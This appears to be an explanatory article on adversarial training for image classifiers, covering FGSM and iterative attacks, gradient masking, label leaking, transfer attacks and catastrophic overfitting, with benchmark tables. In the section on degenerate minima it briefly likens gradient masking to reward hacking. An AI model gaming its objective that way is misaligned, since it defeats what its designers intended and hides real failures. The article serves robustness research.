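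These measurements don't show how well newer detectors would withstand the same attacks. The 2026 experiments by Salvatore and colleagues show that ordinary networks without such defences still have the underlying weakness. Adversarial training on photographs seems to help, both in those experiments and in a test by Meinke and colleagues. They found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was already quite resistant to attacks on out-of-distribution images, and that adding ProoD's small network improved its results in almost every test.

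## Why resisting one step does not show robustness

A classifier can resist a single-step attack either because no allowed change to the image would cause an error, or because such a change exists but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to it. Accuracy after one step doesn't distinguish between these cases. The first large experiment with adversarial training, in 2016, produced a network that resisted single-step attacks mainly because its gradient had become misleading.

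### The ImageNet experiment

Researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 before Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied it to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples made with the least-likely-class step. They drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) for every example, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget.

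The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly. Both attacks target the least likely class. The iterative attack changes each pixel by 1/255 per step and takes 20 steps at the largest budget.

| Network | Attack | No attack | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single-step | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Adversarially trained | Single-step | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
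| Ordinary | Iterative | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Adversarially trained | Iterative | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Adversarial training was almost completely successful against the single-step attack but gave little or no protection against the iterative attack. Under the single-step attack at $\epsilon=16$, it raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, while lowering accuracy on clean photographs by less than one percentage point. Under the iterative attack, the adversarially trained network got 1.5% right, hardly more than the ordinary network's 0.7%. When the iterative attack had no target and only raised the loss, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.2% against 25.9%.

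Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. The following year, Mądry and colleagues successfully used iterative examples for training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Label leaking

In the same experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute the step, and found that accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean photographs, 86.2% of those attacked with a budget of 2, and 87.0% of those attacked with a budget of 16. The attack with a budget of 16 must therefore have corrected the network's label for at least a tenth of the test images.

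They attribute this to label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the correct label from FGSM's change because the change is so simple and predictable. This is clearest in two-class logistic regression, where FGSM subtracts the pattern $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ from every image of the first class and adds it to every image of the second. Another classifier that could detect whether the pattern was added or subtracted could determine the label from that alone. In a deep network the pattern also varies with the image, but evidently not enough to hide the label.

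Tests can avoid label leaking by computing the step from the network's predicted label. When the prediction is wrong, the step encodes the wrong label, so recognising the pattern doesn't help the network. The least-likely-class step also avoids leaking. A network trained and tested with it had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images at $\epsilon=16$, with no sign of leaking.

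The choice matters more for training. Kurakin and colleagues trained several networks for 90,000 steps and tested them with FGSM at $\epsilon=16$. Accuracy was 36.7% without adversarial training, 40.0% with training against the predicted label, and 72.2% with training on the least-likely-class step. Training on random noise didn't help.

Label leaking had probably gone unnoticed because the effect is small on MNIST. When Kurakin and colleagues retested the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, fewer than the errors the attack caused.

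Avoiding the correct label may not fully remove the effect. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) saw higher accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images even when they made the images without the correct labels. To explain this, they compared the gradient at a photograph with the gradient at the attacked image. In their adversarially trained networks, the two were slightly negatively correlated for budgets between about 1 and 3 out of 255. Once the image has moved that far, going further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so the attack starts to help the network.

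This is one way label leaking can happen. If a step meant to raise the loss for the correct label lowers it instead, the network can correctly classify an image it had previously misclassified. If the step used the predicted label, the same reversal would mostly strengthen the network's existing answer, whether right or wrong.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports an extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network trained entirely on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. The network labelled 55.2% of clean images correctly. It looked almost perfect against FGSM, with 99.1% of attacked images labelled correctly, but it labelled none correctly after a seven-step attack.

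### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training on single-step examples can go wrong like this. Adversarial training is meant to find a network $h$ whose loss stays low under the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \eta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L_h(x+\eta,\, y)\Big]$$

Finding the worst change is too expensive, so single-step training uses the FGSM example instead:

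$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y)\big]$$

The difficulty is that $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ comes from the gradient of $h$ itself. Changing the weights changes how the network responds to the example, but it also changes which example the attack produces. The training loss can therefore reach a minimum in two very different ways:

- The network is robust. Even the worst change within the budget causes little loss, so the FGSM example does too.
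- The network's gradient has become useless. Changes that cause a high loss still exist, but FGSM no longer finds them, so $L_h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y)$ is far below the true maximum.

Tramèr and colleagues call the useless-gradient solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Both solutions can give a low training loss, since the loss contains only the FGSM example.

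A small change in the loss can make FGSM fail, as an image with a single pixel value shows. Suppose the loss climbs steeply as the value falls and stays near zero as it rises. FGSM lowers the value and causes an error. Now suppose training adds a tiny wrinkle to the loss, so that right at the original image the loss increases as the value rises. FGSM then raises the value and causes no error. The loss still climbs steeply at lower values, and an attack that started just below the wrinkle would find that climb.

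This is a form of gradient masking, in which harmful changes still exist but the gradient no longer points to them. Masking can also occur when the gradient is zero. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out which had happened to the ImageNet network.

In a test on 1,000 images, the single-step least-likely-class attack produced on average about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained network from 2016.

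The single-step and iterative attacks also pointed in less similar directions after training. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. Two random sign patterns on an image of this size would typically score about 0.002 in absolute value, so the single step on the ordinary network shared a good deal with the iterative attack, and most of that similarity was gone after training.

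The average length of the gradient was 0.10 in the ordinary network and 0.17 in the trained one, so the trained network responded more strongly to tiny changes. A flat loss therefore couldn't explain these results. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the trained network's loss around individual photographs, they saw that it curved sharply very close to the photograph, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther out.

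In a further test, researchers constructed up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations for each of 500 correctly labelled photographs, all partly aligned with the gradient, and counted how many fooled the network. With perturbation budgets of 10 or more, none of them fooled the trained network on about 80% of the photographs. On most of the others, at least 90 did. The training thus seems to have made the gradient useless for attacking most images while leaving the network highly vulnerable on the rest.

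Wiyatno and colleagues concluded from results like these that single-step examples are so simple that a network can easily overfit to them. Tramèr and colleagues argued that overfitting is only part of the explanation. If a network had merely learned to handle one sort of perturbation, perturbations computed from it would still fool other networks. But the perturbations computed from their network were weak when tested on other networks.

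The masking develops during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD. At a budget of 8/255, the two losses were close after 4,000 training steps and far apart after 60,000. By the end, a larger FGSM step didn't always increase the loss, though it did for a network trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, robustness to iterative attacks can collapse suddenly as the masking develops.

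### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curves are confined to the immediate surroundings of the photograph, an attacker can avoid them by computing the gradient somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that does this, R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big)$$

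Here $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $r_i$ for every pixel value from a normal distribution, and keep only its sign.
2. Move each pixel value up or down by $\alpha$ according to that sign. The result, $x'$, is the photograph with faint noise over it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x'$ instead of at $x$.
4. Move each pixel value by $\epsilon-\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
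5. Clip the result to the valid pixel range.

The two moves add up to at most $\epsilon$, so the final image stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In the ImageNet tests, $\alpha$ was half of $\epsilon$. So, apart from clipping and zero slopes, a pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ if the random sign agrees with the gradient's sign and returns to its original value if they disagree.

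On a perfectly linear classifier, the random step would weaken the attack. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 4.82. R+FGSM with $\alpha=\epsilon/2$ lowers it by about 2.41, because only half the budget follows the gradient and the effects of the random half almost cancel out. The model would still mislabel an image with a score of 2, but with 60% confidence instead of 94%.

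Real networks gave the opposite result. The table shows error rates in percent, with a budget of 16/256 and the step aimed at the least likely class. The last column shows the error rates under an iterative attack with just two steps, each using half the budget.

| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
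| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The direct single-step attack raised the trained Inception v3's error rate by less than five percentage points over its ordinary rate of 22.0%. When the attack took a random step first, the error rate was 64.8%. Both attacks used the same network and budget, and adding the random step required no additional gradients.

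The most revealing comparison is between the attacks in the last two columns. Both finish with a gradient step of half the budget, but one uses the first half for random noise and the other for a step along the gradient at the photograph. Against the trained Inception v3, random noise worked better, by 64.8% to 58.3%, so the gradient at the photograph gave a worse first step than a random direction did.

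Measurements by Na and colleagues suggest why this can happen. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient changed faster along the direction of the gradient step than along a random direction. Training had repeatedly lowered the loss at the points that the gradient step reached, so an attacker who follows the gradient arrives where training has had the most effect. A random step reaches a point that training hasn't specifically altered, where the gradient is more likely to reflect the wider shape of the loss.

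The trained Inception ResNet v2 is an exception. Two gradient steps beat the random start on it by 41.6% to 37.5%, so its gradient at the photograph was poor but still better than noise.

The random step also made the attack stronger on ordinary networks, where gradient masking was not expected. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the training and test images than farther away. Another part of the explanation may be that halving the gradient step weakens the attack little or not at all on the ordinary Inception v3. In the 2016 accuracy figures for that network, a least-likely-class step of 4/255 or 8/255 lowered accuracy slightly more than one of 16/255. Even a small benefit from the random start would then make the combined attack stronger than the full gradient step alone.

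A random start doesn't always strengthen a single-step attack. Compared with plain FGSM, R+FGSM raised the error rate of three out of five ordinary MNIST networks, left one unchanged and lowered one slightly. Wang and Zhang found that a random start clearly weakened the attack on CIFAR-10 networks that didn't mask their gradients. One such network labelled 55.8% of images correctly under plain FGSM and 63.6% when the attack began with random noise. When the gradient at the original image already gives a good attack direction, the noise only uses up part of the allowed perturbation.

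A network that withstands a single step from a random start can also fail completely under a multi-step attack. Wang and Zhang trained another CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-class steps. Its accuracy was 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% under FGSM and 86.2% under FGSM with a random start, but 0.0% under a seven-step attack. The random start therefore revealed only a small part of the network's vulnerability. Training on R+FGSM examples leads to a similar problem. When Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST, the network had more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

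### Examples borrowed from another network

An attacker can also get around a misleading gradient by using a different network's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues made single-step examples on several ImageNet networks and tested them on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Its error rate was 36.3% on examples made on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on examples made on Inception v3 itself. Examples from each of the other four networks caused more errors than its own.

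A direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one, because it can use the target's weights. On the ordinary Inception v3, the direct attack caused an error rate of 69.6%, compared with 43.8% for the best transferred attack. When a transferred attack does more damage, there must be harmful changes to the input that an attack using the target's own gradient does not find.

The adversarially trained Inception v3 also produced weaker examples for attacking other networks. Its examples caused 31.1% errors on the ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. This is evidence that the training weakened the perturbations themselves, in addition to teaching the network to tolerate a familiar one.

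An adversarially trained network can still be a good source of transferable adversarial examples. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a very small Euclidean perturbation budget usually produced examples that transferred better than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper used targeted iterative attacks, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that gradient masking is what weakened the 2017 examples.

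Networks trained in similar ways can have similar weaknesses. Na and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, starting from different random weights, on single-step adversarial examples. They then made adversarial examples on one network, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on the other. The second network labelled 82.7% of the single-step examples correctly, but only 28.5% of the iterative ones. An attacker who knows how a network was trained can therefore train another the same way, make iterative examples on it, and use them against the original.

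Because the problem comes from a network influencing its own training examples, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. For Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error rate among 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, with an error rate of 20.2% on clean images. The network ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers couldn't see its weights. For attackers who do have the weights, iterative attacks and random starts remained about as effective as before.

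### Do single-step examples transfer better?

Kurakin and colleagues had noticed that iterative examples, which easily broke their trained network, transferred less well than single-step ones. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights. They also found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker without access to the weights would find the most dangerous attacks hard to use.

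The size of the difference depended on which images were counted. The test used two ordinary Inception v3 networks with different starting weights. Among examples that had fooled the source network, 56% of FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 46% of untargeted iterative examples and 13% of iterative examples aimed at the least likely class. Across all attacked images, the second network's error rates were 52%, 51% and 32%, respectively. FGSM's lead over the untargeted iterative attack almost disappeared, partly because FGSM failed more often on the source. The 32% overstates the effect of the least-likely-class attack, since such a network mislabels about 22% of clean images anyway.

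Other early results contradicted the ranking. When Na and colleagues transferred examples between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the second network labelled 16.2% of single-step examples correctly and 2.7% of iterative ones. They tested four combinations of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and single-step examples transferred better in only one, from an adversarially trained network to an ordinary one.

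*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still repeats the old ranking, in which iterative methods attack the source network better than single-step methods but transfer worse. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) instead says that both FGSM and PGD often overfit to the source network.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence, in a large benchmark. It used ResNet-50 to make untargeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network mislabelled.

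| Network | FGSM | Plain iterative | Iterative with momentum | Maximin expected flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 88.3 |

VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers. FGSM outperformed the plain iterative attack on all twelve networks and defences other than the source, although by less than one percentage point on two of them. The 2016 ranking therefore still holds for the simplest version of each attack.

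It no longer holds after a small improvement to the iterative attack. The momentum version adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones and steps in the direction of the total, so details that matter at only one step have less influence. This version overtook FGSM on eleven of the twelve. The attack in the last column looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss. An error that persists throughout a neighbourhood is more likely to carry over to a network whose decision boundaries are in slightly different places. Taking many steps evidently doesn't prevent transfer if the attack avoids fitting the fine details of the source network.

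FGSM's advantage over plain iterative attacks also appears when the target isn't a neural network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made CIFAR-10 examples on a neural network and tested them on older kinds of classifier that use hand-designed summaries of the edges in an image. FGSM did more damage than PGD in every case. They describe this as a reversal of the usual order between neural networks. PGD does do more damage to the network used to make the examples, but in the benchmark it didn't always do more when the examples were transferred to other networks.

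Part of FGSM's lead may come from making larger changes, since an iterative attack can move a pixel value back and forth and leave it short of the limit. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, compared the attacks on a malware detector. FGSM's highest success rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD, but PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in Euclidean norm. The researchers attribute the difference in success to overfitting, but their experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of size.

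Poor transfer no longer gives ordinary networks much of the protection that reassured Kurakin and colleagues. In the benchmark, the plain iterative attack produced an error rate of 17.7% on Inception v3, and the strongest attack in the table produced 91.4%. On an adversarially trained network in the same benchmark, the same change of attack raised the error rate only from 39.7% to 47.6%.

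## Training on single-step examples and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because it includes an attack on each batch of images before the weight update. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. Each attack step adds another pair, so training against seven-step PGD takes eight pairs per batch, and training against single-step FGSM takes two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed both on CIFAR-10. One epoch, which covers all the training images once, took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, close to the expected ratio of four.

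Training on single-step examples seemed useless despite the computation it saved, because the resulting networks kept failing against iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues measured 18.0% accuracy under PGD after training on R+FGSM examples, which suggested that even a random start did not help. But when Wong and colleagues repeated this training ten times, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. Some runs must have ended far above the average and others far below, so a single result of 18.0% was weak evidence about the method.

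### A different random start

The idea for a better method came from "free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It takes single steps of size $\epsilon$, yet the networks it trains withstand PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that it starts each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one. Since that perturbation was computed for different images, it can't be a well-chosen starting point for the new ones, so they suspected that almost any nonzero start would work.

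Their own recipe for each batch is:

1. Draw a random change for every pixel value, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient at the changed image.
3. Move every pixel value by $1.25\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the total change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
5. Update the weights on the result.

When R+FGSM splits its budget evenly between the random move and the gradient step, it changes each pixel by 0 or $\pm\epsilon$, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. Wong and colleagues varied the start and the step separately on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and ten runs of each combination.

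| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform, up to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform, up to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start accounts for most of the improvement, and the larger step helps only when combined with it.

On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and tested each network with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times from different random points. The last column below, calculated from the start and the step, gives the share of pixel values that end up changed by the full budget, ignoring any clipping to the valid pixel range.

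| Start | Step (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Pixel values at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Uniform | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 50% |
| Uniform | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 62.5% |
| Uniform | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 100% |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, as "free" training does, gave 42.37%, so the start doesn't have to be random.

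Both networks that failed had trained only on images in which every pixel value had been changed by the maximum of 8/255. A step of 16/255 cancels the effect of the random start, since it moves even a change that starts at −8/255 to +8/255. Wong and colleagues think that such a network learns to resist only these maximum changes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the resulting changes fell between zero and the maximum than on a sound network, where most were near the maximum. But lack of variety can't fully explain the collapse, because robust accuracy fell to zero for every step size above 11/255, and a step of 12/255 would still leave a quarter of the pixel values short of the maximum change.

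Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. This holds on MNIST, where the two kinds of network scored 88.77% and 89.90% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. They also used an exact solver to find the true robust accuracy of these small networks at a budget of 0.1, and got 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Gradient masking can't explain that result, since the solver doesn't depend on gradients. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 50.69% and single-step training 46.06%, but PGD training took 69 minutes and single-step training took 12.

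The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network trained to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with about 83 hours for the original PGD code. Most of that reduction came from the learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic rather than the single step. With the same two changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes.

### A collapse within 100 batches

In the failed runs, the networks were fairly robust for a while, but then their accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on their training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. They preserved some of the robustness by running five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy suddenly fell. With this early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 38.86% for the network trained from a zero start and 40.38% for the one trained with a step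 of 16/255, but both had only about 71% accuracy on clean images.

Checking the network once per epoch is too infrequent to show how the collapse happens. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs. The table compares the last version of the network saved before the collapse with the next one saved.

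| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Before the collapse, the single-step perturbation pointed in nearly the same direction as the PGD perturbation. Afterwards the two directions were unrelated, so the training attack no longer found harmful changes. The network was in effect training on clean images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy.

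Monitoring training with a weak iterative attack can make this collapse look like an improvement in robustness. Pan also tested the network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, and its accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while the network lost most of its robustness.

The warning before a collapse is short. In smoothed curves from three runs, Pan found that the cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. In the run above, the similarity was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint, so smoothing may have stretched out the decline. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even shorter warning in its own CIFAR-10 run, where two measures of gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775 and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825.

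Some images fail earlier than others. Of the images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have only a small initial lead in logits on these images. Images failed in a similar order on a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Remedies on equal terms

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, schedules and amounts of data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times under the same conditions, for 100 epochs and without extra data. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Pan later tested a new method under the same protocol, with four runs on each dataset.

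| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 33 min |
| Uniform random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 44 min |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 49 min |
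| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 43 min |
| Penalties with weight resets (Pan) | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 63 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had done best against PGD on held-out images during training. A network that collapsed late was therefore scored on its earlier robustness, which is why plain FGSM scores 37% rather than zero. The wide spread for the uniform random start suggests that it doesn't reliably prevent collapse in a run of this length. Wong and colleagues trained for only 30 epochs in the comparison above.

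N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result, so some training images lie outside the region where the network will be tested. This requires no extra computation, and it improved on the ordinary random start by almost five points and removed most of the variation between runs.

GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at two neighbouring points have different directions. It scored about the same as N-FGSM but took nearly three times as long to train, because its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it took ten hours, two more than PGD training.

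Consistency penalties compare the network's outputs instead of its gradients. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training and penalises differences between the outputs at that starting point and at the finished adversarial example. NuAT forms a matrix of the differences between clean and attacked logits across a batch and penalises the sum of its singular values. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100. LIET, which removes label information during training, was the strongest fast method in the benchmark on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

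Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. They clearly surpass it only when PGD training is run without weight averaging, which scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10. With averaging, which the fast methods also used, PGD training beat every fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET beat PGD training with averaging by 19.88% to 19.77%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

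### Choosing the step size from curvature

Other methods adjust the step size during training. Earlier ones set it by reinforcement learning, by the size of the gradient, or by how similar the starting noise is to the gradient's direction. The benchmark includes none of these three. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, uses the curvature of the loss.

Suppose the loss rises along the attack direction, but its slope falls to a fraction $r$ of the starting value over a distance $\alpha$. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at a distance of $\alpha/(1-r)$. The loss is highest there, and a longer step would overshoot. SORA turns this into a rule for the largest step:

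$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\epsilon,\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the random start, $g'$ is the gradient at the attacked image, and $\alpha_0$ is fixed at 0.02, or about 5/255. If the gradient hasn't changed, $r$ is 1 and the step limit is at its maximum of $2\epsilon$, which is 16/255 for the usual budget. The limit falls to about 10/255 if the slope has halved, and to 2.5/255 if it has reversed completely. Each pixel value then takes a step of random size between zero and this limit.

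Measuring curvature directly would take a lot of computation, but training already computes $g$ for the attack and nearly all of $g'$ for the weight update. SORA sets the next step using a running average of $r$ from earlier batches, so it needs no additional passes.

On CIFAR-10, the rule kept the step at its maximum almost throughout, so the adaptation made little difference. It was far more useful on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where the step kept changing. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, including on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

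| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

AAER penalises adversarial examples that have a lower loss than the original image, which become common when a network collapses. Teymourian and colleagues tested each rival method with the best settings from earlier work instead of tuning it to each dataset, which may have hurt the rivals' results. They also tried tuning the rivals, but found no settings that did well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets, so a method that works on CIFAR-10 can evidently fail almost completely on another dataset.

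### Resetting the weights

Pan noticed that a running average of the weights kept its robustness during the collapse. The average gives each new set of weights a share of 0.05%, so it changes slowly. While the current weights fell from 44% to 11% under PGD, the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. (Pan had to recompute the averaged network's normalisation statistics first, since otherwise it performed no better than chance.)

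The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with two consistency penalties, one of them the NuAT penalty. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while none of the four runs that allowed resets collapsed.

Those four runs are weaker evidence for the resets than they seem, because only one triggered a reset and the other three survived without one. A better test used the same run with two reset thresholds, and the two versions were identical through epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the run reset at the first abnormal epoch and finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, it reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%. No resets occurred in the main CIFAR-100 runs, so the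 record of 27.15% there is due to the penalties. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

### What causes the collapse?

In most accounts, the loss stops being nearly linear around the training images, so a single gradient no longer points to the harmful changes. Teymourian and colleagues propose that this happens because every attack takes a large step of fixed size, which lets the network lower the training loss just by bending the loss surface around the points where those steps land. They call this epsilon overfitting. When they attacked a collapsed network with FGSM at different step sizes, accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. The larger step was less harmful than the smaller one along the same line, which couldn't happen if the loss kept rising along it.

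Their tests of SORA's components on PathMNIST partly support this. Without the adaptive step size, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, but removing the random variation between pixel values lowered it only to 45.35%. Adapting the step size to the curvature therefore seems more important than giving different pixels different steps, at least on this dataset.

Pan looks for the cause in how the weights change during training. At several points after the collapse, he compared the averaged weights with the current ones and tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the two. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more. Pan's explanation is that random fluctuations in training move the weights in this direction, and that training doesn't move them back because the loss barely changes.

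The flat path explains why training doesn't repair the damage, but it explains less well why the damage happens. An average of the weights resists drift only if the drift is random, and Pan acknowledges that in plain FGSM training the weights drift in a persistent direction and eventually pull the average with them. Resets therefore did little for plain FGSM, which reached only 38.34% with them. The flat path was measured in plain FGSM training, so something other than random fluctuation must have been pushing those weights.

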